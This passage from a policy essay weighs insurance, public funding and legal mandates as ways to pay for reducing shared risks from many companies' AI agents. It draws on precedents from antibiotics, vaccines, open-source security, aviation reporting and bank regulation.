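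Neither comparison shows that insurance made companies safer. Insurers reject careless applicants, so insured companies may already have been more careful before they bought insurance. An insurer can also pay out less by choosing safer customers, charging more or covering less. A stronger study would track similar companies before and after some of them bought insurance.

Cyber insurers have improved their methods. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require a second proof of identity at login, a precaution that already existed. In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView to pool data, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies went on sale. Pooling had proved valuable in anaesthesia long before, but cyber insurers saw their claims records as an advantage over rivals.

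Insurers also carry only a small part of the largest shared losses. Trout gives estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion for insured losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, out of a total cost in the tens of billions. If insurers bear 5% of such losses, a $10 million research programme must prevent $200 million of damage to recover its cost through lower claims.

### AI cover in 2026

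Most insurers that cover damage by AI agents did not choose to do so. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability that do not mention AI. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard.

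Insurers are starting to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that the trend continued in August. Some British insurers have instead begun to state that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

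Companies can buy dedicated AI insurance, but insurers limit cover to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, while lawsuits against AI developers already involve billions of dollars.

AI exclusions make it clear who will pay, and they stop insurers from selling cover they have never priced. They also remove an insurer's reason to study the danger, because the insurer no longer has money at stake. Under earlier policies that did not mention AI, insurers could be liable for AI losses but did not know how large those losses might be.

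Accumulation risk, the risk that many policyholders will claim at once, helps to explain insurers' caution, because three model providers hold about 80% of the market. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit, and every customer has a 1% chance each year of a loss that uses up the limit. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500.

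Now suppose 270 of the customers use the same provider, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and all of them lose the full amount if it fails. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the provider's failure alone would cost the insurer $2.7 billion. The insurer must then keep much more money in reserve, charge more or sell less cover. Many insurers therefore want to exclude failures of the underlying model. Such exclusions are difficult to apply, because without detailed records insurers often can't tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

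### A crash-test institute for agents

Accumulation modelling estimates how bad such a year could be. Specialist firms already do this for hurricanes and cyberattacks. They define an event, work out which policies it would affect, and estimate the size of loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Trout and colleagues want them to do the same for AI.

The estimates would be rough, because they could not draw on physics and many past events as hurricane models do. Even a rough scenario can be useful if it makes insurers notice a danger. Trout notes that life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Likewise, an insurer that studied a scenario in which one AI provider failed might discover that hundreds of its policies, in several departments, depended on that provider.

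To reduce the danger itself rather than only model it, Trout and colleagues propose a research body based on the highway institute and funded by insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers. It would study risks among large groups of agents and develop common protections. These include firewalls that stop malicious messages from passing between companies, and circuit breakers that slow or pause groups of agents that behave abnormally, as stock exchanges halt trading. Perhaps fifty researchers work full-time on emergent failures, so even a small institute could make a difference.

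The component market needs remedies such as a circuit breaker, which no manufacturer would adopt alone. An insurer could require one as a condition of cover, but customers might move to a rival insurer that did not. Reinsurers could prevent this by asking every insurer they support to require a circuit breaker, if competition law allowed it. Pooling claims data is easier because American law already lets insurers do it.

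The proposal's main weakness is that insurers may not pay for the harm the institute is meant to prevent. The hospital-bed maker that stops work for lack of a component probably could not claim on its policy, because business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, such as a fire. The manufacturers whose agents emptied the warehouses would probably owe the bed maker nothing, so their insurers would pay nothing, and no insurer would then save money by preventing the shortage.

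Insurers could change this by selling factories cover against shortages, whatever the cause. They would then have a reason to study purchasing agents and would not have to prove who was at fault. But their contracts would be with the victims, which would give them no influence over the agents' owners. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance "likely will not work without liability" as a way to make AI companies bear their costs. The highway institute has got round a similar problem by publishing ratings that car buyers use. Ratings are less likely to work for purchasing agents, because a manufacturer might prefer the agent that buys most aggressively.

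### Do agents meet the conditions for success?

Trout's 2025 article sets out when insurance is likely to reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout finished the research before joining the underwriting company and without its funding. Trout first considers whether companies already have too little reason to take care, which is clearly true of harm between agents, and then whether insurers can correct this.

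| What helps insurers reduce harm | Harm between many companies' agents |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, which insurers can afford to inspect | Thousands of deployers, but only three main model providers |
| Clear liability, preferably without proof of fault | Often unclear, and sometimes no liability at all |
| Large losses that the policy covers | Large possible losses that policies cap or exclude |
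| Dangers that change slowly enough to study | Models and tools that change every few months |
| Accidents, since criminals adapt to precautions | Both accidents and attacks |
| A specialist insurer or a mutual | Mostly general insurers, with a few specialists |
| One insurer with most of the market | Many competing insurers |

Agents do badly on most of these conditions, and liability is the most serious problem. Trout accepts that insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms" and with harm with no clear chain of causes. The component shortage fits this description well.

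The model providers are more promising, because they are few, large and able to change many agents at once. Trout would require the leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, including systemic risks from the widespread use of agents. Cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent would not count. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, so Trout expects the developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers create a pool like the nuclear one.

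When a court divides the damages from a shared disaster among several companies, each has less incentive to prevent it. A mutual insurer that covered them all could also restore that incentive, because preventing the disaster would save it the whole amount, up to the policies' limits, whichever company's agents were to blame. It could therefore afford research that no member would fund, and it could make its members act on the results.

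The law would still have to make the providers liable for the harm, preferably without requiring proof of fault. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's care with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding, and would have little reason to fund research that showed what more its members should do.

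## Has public funding filled gaps that companies left?

Governments and charities can fund research into dangers that no insurer expects to pay for, such as the component shortage. They can pay in advance through grants, pay for results through prizes or promises to buy, or pay for the upkeep of something many people already share.

### When to pay for attempts, results or upkeep

Suppose a funder wants a test that predicts how a mixed group of AI agents will behave in a market. Each attempt to build one costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success. If the funder pays for attempts one after another, it will need ten on average. If it offers a prize instead, the prize must be at least $10 million for a team to risk $1 million on a 10% chance of winning it. Either way, a working test costs the funder about $10 million.

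Whether a prize or a grant works better depends partly on who can judge the odds of success. If teams know their own chances and the funder does not, a prize discourages teams with no real chance, while grants may attract them. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) make this case for paying by results, though they want such payments to supplement grants. A university or small company may be unable to spend $1 million before it wins anything, so it needs a grant. A prize also requires a definition of success that a judge can check, and teams will work on whatever the definition rewards.

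Neither method suits work that never ends, such as maintaining widely used free software. Maintenance has no moment of success to reward, and a two-year grant leaves open who will pay in the third year.

### Drugs that doctors keep in reserve

The more people take an antibiotic, the sooner bacteria become resistant to it, so doctors save new ones for infections that older drugs can't cure. *Non-Traditional Antibacterial Agents Relevant to the WHO 2024 Priority Pathogens* points out that restricting a drug's use to keep it effective also keeps its sales low. Everyone who might catch a resistant infection benefits from having the drug available, but the company earns money only from the few who take it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

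CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, has given grants for the early development of antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostic tests since 2016. Its director, Kevin Outterson, told CIDRAP News in *At 5 years, CARB-X celebrates progress on antibiotic development* (2021) that the US government originally hoped for about 20 projects in five years, with a couple reaching human trials. By July 2026 it had funded 123 projects, 28 of which had entered or completed human trials (CARB-X, 2026). Three products are on sale, all listed by CARB-X as diagnostics. After ten years and $506 million, the grants have not yet brought a new antibiotic to market, though drugs that were in early development in 2016 could easily take longer.

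An independent study in *Health Affairs Scholar* found that projects funded by CARB-X had nearly five times the odds of reaching human trials, compared with unfunded projects of similar quality. CARB-X's announcement misreported this as "five times more likely". Five times the odds would mean that about 36% of funded projects reached trials if 10% of unfunded ones did, or about 68% if 30% did. The difference is large in either case, but CARB-X's experts may have chosen projects with promise that the study's measure of quality missed.

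These results suggest that the grants paid for work that companies would not have done otherwise. The grants also seem to have attracted private money. In a survey reported in CARB-X's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 60% of developers said its support had given them access to other capital, although grant recipients have a reason to speak well of their funder. The independent study found no statistically significant effect on whether projects and companies kept going. Grants can help a company develop a drug, but they don't make the drug's market profitable.

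Six of the G7 governments, the European Commission and three foundations fund CARB-X, so a project can survive if one of them withdraws. But CARB-X has invested only about $50 million a year, while a study the Commission published in 2023 reported broad agreement that the world needs an extra $250 million to $400 million a year in grants of this kind.

Public money can also take a drug through to approval. In December 2025 American regulators approved zoliflodacin, the first new treatment developed specifically for gonorrhoea in decades. It came from the non-profit GARDP, which described the approval in its *Annual Report 2025* as proof that development without a profit motive can work.

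### Britain's antibiotic subscriptions

Britain has tried to fix the antibiotic market itself. In July 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) began paying Pfizer and Shionogi a fixed annual fee for one antibiotic each, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. Chemistry World's *UK takes subscription approach for new antibiotics* puts the fee at up to £10 million a year for ten years, but Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the first contracts ran for only three years, with an option to extend.

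Both drugs were already on sale, so the payments can't have caused their invention. The pilot showed that a health service can pay for a drug's availability instead of its use, but that the fee is hard to set. *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials* (2025) reports "profound uncertainty" in the estimates of what the two drugs were worth to the NHS.

A larger scheme has moved so slowly that a small company could go bankrupt while waiting for a contract. The NHS invited bids in August 2024 for contracts worth £5 million to £20 million a year each, from a total budget of £100 million a year, as The Pharmaceutical Journal reported at the time. In June 2026 a minister said that a panel was still assessing the products, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026) gives the latest timetable.

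Ten years at the top fee would come to £200 million, well below the usual cost of developing a drug once failures are included. Britain is a small part of the world market, so its fee can be fair and still too small to persuade a company to start developing a drug. Other countries would have to make similar promises, but each would benefit even if only the others paid. *Historicising the empty pipeline*, a critical history, argues that grants and payments for results have failed to keep large companies in antibiotics and that the subsidies needed continue to grow.

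### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They would pay only when manufacturers delivered the vaccine. Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design this arrangement, called an advance market commitment.

Manufacturers had to offer the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return they received a subsidy on their early sales, and each company's share of the fund was proportional to the supply it promised. A company that committed to 30 million doses a year, out of an expected need of 200 million, would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This rule gave companies a reason to build bigger factories. With a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund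 slowly.

The commitment did little for research. Two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors chose pneumococcal disease. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found that the commitment had very little influence on when new vaccines won approval. The final evaluation, as summarised by Gavi, which ran the scheme, also found no evidence that it sped up new products. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019, after also receiving substantial grants.

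There is better evidence that the commitment increased supply. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this compares only two vaccines, and the final evaluators thought demand for the pneumococcal vaccine might have been high anyway because pneumococcal disease killed so many children.

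Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving 700,000 lives in about ten years. That may be much too high, because *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness* (Chen 2024) puts the deaths prevented at 697,000 across 112 countries from 2000 to 2030, with a plausible range from 359,000 to just over a million. Both figures are for the vaccine's total effect, and the commitment deserves credit only for the part that would not have happened without it.

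The sharpest dispute is over price. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines, and that shortages still left an estimated 26 million children without access. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little would have been worse than paying too much. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. Boston Consulting Group found that the companies had planned some of their new capacity before the commitment, so part of the subsidy probably paid for factories they would have built anyway.

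Kremer and colleagues also warn that politics favours nearly complete targets. Companies with a product close to market have more reason to lobby, and politicians want successes while they are still in office. A similar promise for agent safety could easily reward software that security vendors were about to sell anyway.

### Free software and the flaw called Heartbleed

Much of the internet runs on free software that volunteers maintain. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts connections to websites. The flaw, called Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of about 17% of the web's secure servers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although it also earned money from contract work.

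Companies responded first. Within weeks, about a dozen of them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected software, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. James Walden, in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), found that the project became more active and improved its code and working practices afterwards. So companies will sometimes pay for a public good when the sum is small, the danger is obvious and a recent incident has alarmed them all.

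They paid less attention to programs that had not yet caused a disaster. In December 2021 a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, another volunteer project used by thousands of companies. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in took half a second too long and discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer in order to plant it.

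Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022 to pay for maintaining open-source software before an emergency. By 2025 it had invested more than €20 million in about 60 projects, including Log4j. It commissions specific jobs, such as security audits and the repair of old code, and has begun to pay some maintainers directly. Its funding depends on the German federal budget. Nobody has measured how many serious flaws this work has prevented. The agency may also be paying for work that rich companies could fund themselves, but they had left it unfunded for years, so public money has probably displaced little private spending.

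### A catalogue with one funder

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government funding. In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and the catalogue stayed online.

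The catalogue is very good value, because each flaw needs only one number and everyone can use it. It had no backup funder, since companies had no reason to offer money while the US government was paying. In this sense public funding had displaced private funding, and the danger became clear only when the public money nearly stopped. Members of the catalogue's board then announced a foundation to find other donors, and the European Union opened its own database a month later. Rival catalogues protect against a cut in one country's budget, but they could bring back the confusion that a single numbering system was meant to end.

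A public list of incidents among AI agents would be in the same position. It would be cheap to run and useful mainly because everyone used the same one, so it should have several funders from the start.

### Cleaning up other people's computers

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, like those that flooded well-known websites in early 2000. For a 2010 study, Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology and colleagues traced the sources of billions of spam messages and found that 50 internet providers hosted about half of the world's infected machines. A government could therefore work with these providers instead of persuading millions of computer owners one at a time. But in the Dutch market, van Eeten and colleagues found that providers were contacting fewer than 10% of their infected customers. Providers had a good reason not to contact more, because a single support call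 can cost more than a customer brings in for months.

The German government gave about €2 million towards a national help centre, which the internet industry's association opened in 2010. Providers warned customers whose computers were infected, and those customers could then get free cleaning software and advice by telephone. In the Netherlands, providers covering over 90% of the broadband market built a shared system, AbuseHUB, partly funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs. It collected reports of infections and passed each one to the infected customer's provider.

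Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten measured how well such national centres worked in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). They counted machines infected with the Conficker worm by tracking the machines' attempts to contact addresses that the researchers' partners controlled. Six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its creators, nearly a million machines remained infected. Countries with national centres did no better than others once the researchers allowed for differences such as the use of unlicensed software. Conficker was a hard test, since it had become harmless to most people and some providers may have had more urgent infections to deal with. But the centres existed to clean up machines whose owners saw no reason to bother, and they failed to do that with Conficker.

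A later experiment suggests that restricting customers' internet access gets more infected devices cleaned than emailing them does. Çetin, van Eeten and colleagues (2019) worked with a Dutch internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers. The provider emailed some customers and quarantined others, blocking most of their internet access until they dealt with the problem. Within two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers had clean devices. The emails had no detectable effect compared with doing nothing. Up to 74% of devices became clean even when the provider did nothing, because restarting a device removes Mirai.

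Public money paid for information and advice, but only the provider could take the effective step. Similarly, a public centre could warn a company hosting AI agents that one of them was spreading malicious messages, but the warning would achieve little unless the company was willing to suspend the agent.

### A public office for a risk nobody owned

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators could not tell who would lose money, because each bank knew its own trades but nobody could see how all the trades connected. Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to study dangers to the financial system as a whole. The office is the closest precedent for a public body that would study ecosystems of AI agents.

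The law gave the office unusual strength. It could demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary, and set standards for how they reported it. Its money came from a fee on the largest banks, so Congress did not have to vote on its budget every year.

The office's most useful work may be helping to lead an international effort to give every company that trades in financial markets a unique code. Over two million organisations now have one, which makes it much easier to tell when borrowers with different names belong to the same group. The office also publishes a daily index of financial stress and studies how financial trouble could spread.

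Its work on repo, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, shows that data is valuable and hard to get. Regulators knew little about the roughly $2 trillion market in repo deals made directly between two parties. In 2022 nine dealers volunteered a sample of their records. In more than 70% of the lending against US government bonds, the lender had asked for no safety margin in case the bonds fell in value. Hedge funds could therefore borrow very heavily, and a sudden fall in prices might force many of them to sell at once. No single lender could have discovered how common these loans were. The office made reporting compulsory in 2024, 14 years after Congress gave it the power to do so.

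The delay occurred partly because the office had opponents and no natural defenders. In 2013 it published a report on how investment managers could endanger the financial system. The industry and some politicians attacked the report's data and reasoning, and regulators later dropped the idea of treating large managers like large banks. In 2018 the Trump administration planned to cut the office's budget by a quarter and its staff by about a third. The fee on banks kept the office out of Congress's yearly budget, but an administration could still shrink it. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to remove its funding, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill.

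Outside reviews have mostly examined how the office was run. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the office needed to be more open about its plans and progress. Nobody has shown that the office's research prevented a crisis, and showing this would be hard because regulators who act on a warning rarely learn what would have happened if they hadn't. Still, the repo findings provided new knowledge about a shared danger, which liability and insurance have seldom done. Private spending was not a realistic alternative because no company could have obtained its rivals' records.

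### What to fund for agent ecosystems

Grants are the right way to start on the component shortage, because nobody knows what a remedy would look like or could write the rules for a prize. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and the $10 million call led by Google DeepMind and its partners both take this approach. CARB-X's record suggests that such grants can advance research, but that a good idea may then stall because it has no customer. Funders should therefore ask early who would use a remedy. One possible user is a marketplace that could slow its own traffic.

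A prize would make sense once researchers agree on what to measure. It could go to the first team whose tests of individual agents correctly predicted how a mixed group behaved. The judges would have to use agents and markets that the teams had never seen, or the winner might have tailored its tests to the known cases. An emergency team that could pause runaway agents would need funding more like Britain's antibiotic subscriptions, because it would have to be available even if it was seldom used.

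Simulated markets need yearly funding after the first grants have built them, because somebody must keep adding new models.

Funding alone will not give researchers access to the records that companies hold. Funders could obtain some of them through voluntary agreements, as the Office of Financial Research did with nine dealers. Google DeepMind, for example, could offer grant holders some of its data. But companies that share data voluntarily may leave out whatever embarrasses them, and a study of how different companies' AI systems interact is much weaker if one large provider does not take part.

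A public body with the legal power to collect data could solve this, provided it used the power sooner than the financial office did. Monthly totals from the main model providers and marketplaces would be enough at first, without customers' messages or the models themselves. The totals would cover the shared dependencies that Trout and colleagues want to map and how sharply agents' orders rise together after news. If providers and marketplaces used the same code for each owner of agents, the body could combine their figures without counting a company twice.

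## Have legal mandates reduced risks that companies share?

A mandate is a legal duty to take a precaution, run a test or disclose information, whether or not harm has occurred. Nobody has to trace a harm to a culprit before it applies, so it could in principle address the component shortage, for which the hospital-bed maker could probably never win damages. But lawmakers have to know what to require. They need to know the least when they write a duty to disclose, because a company only has to report what went wrong.

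### Letters about stolen data

In 2003 California began requiring companies to notify people when someone had probably stolen their personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had such laws. A notice lets people freeze their credit or close an account before a thief uses it. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the laws' effect from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, using the fact that states passed the laws at different times. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known, so the laws may have prevented about 2% of all identity theft. Identity theft cost Americans roughly $56 billion in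 2005, and 2% of that is more than $1 billion a year.

*State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier estimate, using data up to 2007, put the effect at only 2%, which was not statistically significant. When a newspaper took this as proof that the laws had failed, *Please read more carefully* objected that poor data can hide a real effect. Even the final figure may be too low, for two reasons. A company must follow the law of the state where its customer lives, so companies based in states without a law often had to improve anyway. Notification letters may also prompt some victims to complain to the Commission when they otherwise would not have.

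Romanosky and colleagues point out that companies disclose most breaches only once a law forces them to. The number of known breaches therefore rises after a law passes, even if security improves, so counting breaches would not show whether the law reduced the risk.

The embarrassment of disclosing a breach is probably a weak punishment. In one study that Romanosky and colleagues cite, a company's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a breach and soon recovered. Critics also argued that people who receive too many notification letters stop reading them, and that the laws had only a small externality to correct because businesses already bore about 90% of the cost of identity theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". This may be partly because the laws differ. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*,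 distinguishes them by whether companies must also inform regulators, who can sue, and how likely harm must be before a company has to send a letter.

A letter is useful to someone who can act on it. The bed maker would gain little from a letter explaining that other manufacturers' agents had bought its components, and no single manufacturer could write that letter, since each knows only about its own orders. When several companies each see part of a danger, their reports have to go to someone who can combine them.

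### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken an air traffic controller's clearance to mean they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

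The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA analysts look for patterns, send out warnings and publish the anonymous reports in a searchable public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

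The reports led to new knowledge as well as warnings. In 1981 Charles Billings and William Cheaney reported that more than 70% of the first 28,000 or so reports involved a problem in passing on information, such as a misheard altitude. Findings like this strengthened the case for training crews to communicate, at a time when most training concerned flying skills. No study has isolated the reporting system's effect on accidents, though, because aircraft, radar and training all improved in the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a danger is, since pilots file more when they fear a penalty.

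NASA's system is voluntary, but a 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents, while promising confidentiality and ruling out punishment for what they reported. Reports from Danish controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. The danger had not risen sixtyfold, so controllers must have been leaving nearly all of their near misses unreported before the law.

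Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, as well as a voluntary, anonymous database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's. Protecting those who report is easier to justify for near misses, because there are no victims whom the protection would stop from recovering their losses. The protection would also have to differ from aviation's, because a pilot fears losing a licence, while an AI company fears lawsuits and bad publicity, and engineers who report against their employer's wishes may fear losing their jobs.

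Such a system would work for the attack on Hugging Face, or for a malicious message that one company caught before it spread. But it would miss the early stages of a component shortage, which would show up only in routine figures like those the Office of Financial Research eventually collected from lenders.

### Forged addresses on the internet

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which is where replies are sent. An attacker can put a victim's address on thousands of small requests to servers that give long replies, which then flood the victim. The network that the attacker's computer is on can stop this by discarding outgoing packets whose source addresses do not belong to it. Internet engineers recommended this filter in 1998. The network's operator pays to install and maintain it, but almost all of the benefit goes to victims on other networks.

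No general law requires the filter, so its adoption is a fair test of what companies do voluntarily. The Spoofer project, run by the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), asks volunteers to run a program that sends forged packets from their own connections, and then checks which packets arrive. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019) reports that in the year to August 2019, 21 years after the recommendation, at least a quarter of the networks tested let forged packets out. The project also contacted operators about the problem and confirmed repairs to 352 blocks of addresses, but about ten times as many remained open.

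Three-quarters is a respectable result for a precaution that mainly protects others, but it still leaves attackers many networks to choose from. This is close to Varian's case in which safety depends on whoever makes the least effort.

The figures also suggest that externalities don't explain all of the neglect. At least two-thirds of the networks failed to block packets that arrived from outside with forged internal source addresses. Blocking those packets protects the operator's own machines, so operators acting only in self-interest should have done it first. Many apparently didn't know about the danger or feared breaking something. Both findings come from volunteers' connections, which may not be typical, but the contrast between the two filters is large enough to take seriously. If AI companies neglect multi-agent tests partly through habit or ignorance, free advice and better default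 settings might help before anyone passes a law.

### Passwords in cameras and doorbells

In 2016, the Mirai malware hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. The manufacturers lost nothing when the devices attacked other people's websites. Since 29 April 2024, Britain has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to stop using default passwords that are shared across devices or easy to guess, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

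Some companies have responded. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checks each year whether manufacturers around the world publish a way to report security flaws. The share that did rose from roughly a quarter in 2023 to a little over a third in 2024. The timing fits the British law, but other countries were also preparing rules. Publishing a contact address also doesn't show that a company repairs the flaws people report. Nobody seems to have measured whether British devices now take part in fewer attacks, and old devices with bad passwords will stay in use for years.

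The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including most software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. Most other duties begin in December 2027. They include secure default settings and security updates for a product's expected life, normally at least five years. It is too early to judge the Act by its results.

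One of the later duties deals directly with a public good. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component made by someone else, including free software, must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. Companies that used to fix only their own copy of a program like OpenSSL will thus have to help everyone else who uses it. However, the Act doesn't oblige them to look for flaws that endanger only others.

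The Act will generally cover software agents that customers install, but it will exclude many that run purely as online services. It should slow the spread of malicious messages among the agents it covers, as better passwords slow Mirai. It would not help when a purchasing agent causes a shortage by ordering early, because the agent has no security flaw for its maker to repair.

### Charging banks for the danger they pose to others

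Before 2008, regulators mostly set a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, according to the risk of its own loans and investments. The failure of Lehman Brothers showed how much of the damage could fall on others. An international committee of regulators in Basel therefore agreed in 2011 that the most important banks should hold extra capital. This surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and depends on a score for the bank's size, links to other financial companies, complexity, business across borders and how hard it would be to replace. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge must hold another $20 billion of capital.

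The law requires a bank to hold more capital the more it contributes to shared risk, and banks appear to have responded. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) compared banks on the official list of systemically important banks with other large international banks and found that the listed banks slowed their asset growth. Other rules changed at the same time, some aimed at the same banks, so the slowdown can't all be attributed to the capital surcharge.

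Banks also found a cheaper way to lower their scores. Regulators calculated most scores from year-end figures, and Berry, Khan and Rezende, three Federal Reserve researchers, showed in 2020 that big American banks shrank the relevant activities, especially derivatives, in the fourth quarter. A temporary reduction lowers a bank's surcharge without doing much to protect anyone else. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

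Stress tests estimate whether banks would survive a bad recession. In the first big US test, in early 2009, regulators estimated that the 19 largest banks could lose another $600 billion in two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Private investors supplied most of it once they could see how large the losses might be. The tests became annual, and the ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets at the large banks rose from 5.5% at the start of 2009 to about 12% in 2016. New capital rules would have raised the ratio anyway, but the 2009 test caused some banks to raise money they had not planned to.

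Regulators learned less from later tests. Glasserman and Tangirala, writing for the Office of Financial Research, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could largely predict its result from the previous year's. Cornett and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks improved their capital ratios relative to other banks in the test's starting quarter, then reversed the improvement in the next quarter.

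A stress test protects only against the dangers its designers include. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose and its bonds lost value. It had grown too recently to have taken the annual test, but the test might not have helped, because its main scenario for 2022 had long-term interest rates falling.

### Testing the links between firms

Most of these exercises apply one scenario to each bank separately and leave out much of how the banks would affect each other, even though they are called tests of the financial system. Suppose prices fall and every bank plans to raise cash by selling the same bonds. Each plan may pass on its own, but the combined sales would push the price down so far that no bank raised enough. Testing AI agents one at a time also leaves out much of how they would affect each other.

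The Bank of England came closer to testing the links between firms in its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in 2023. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms said what they would do during ten days of severe market turmoil. The Bank combined their answers, worked out how those actions would affect markets and each other, and asked the firms to respond again. In its final report in November 2024, the Bank described how some funds had expected to borrow more in the repo market than the banks intended to lend them, a mismatch that no participant could have found alone.

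No firm could pass or fail the exercise, so firms had less reason to make their answers look better. But it took more than a year and relied on what people thought they would do in a panic. With software, a regulator could give copies of real purchasing agents the same news about a component, record what they ordered, raise the price accordingly and run them again. It could repeat this thousands of times, with different mixtures of agents, for much less than the cost of interviewing 50 financial firms once.

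### Which AI laws look beyond one company?

Three laws impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for the most capable general-purpose models) | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
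| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and test results, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

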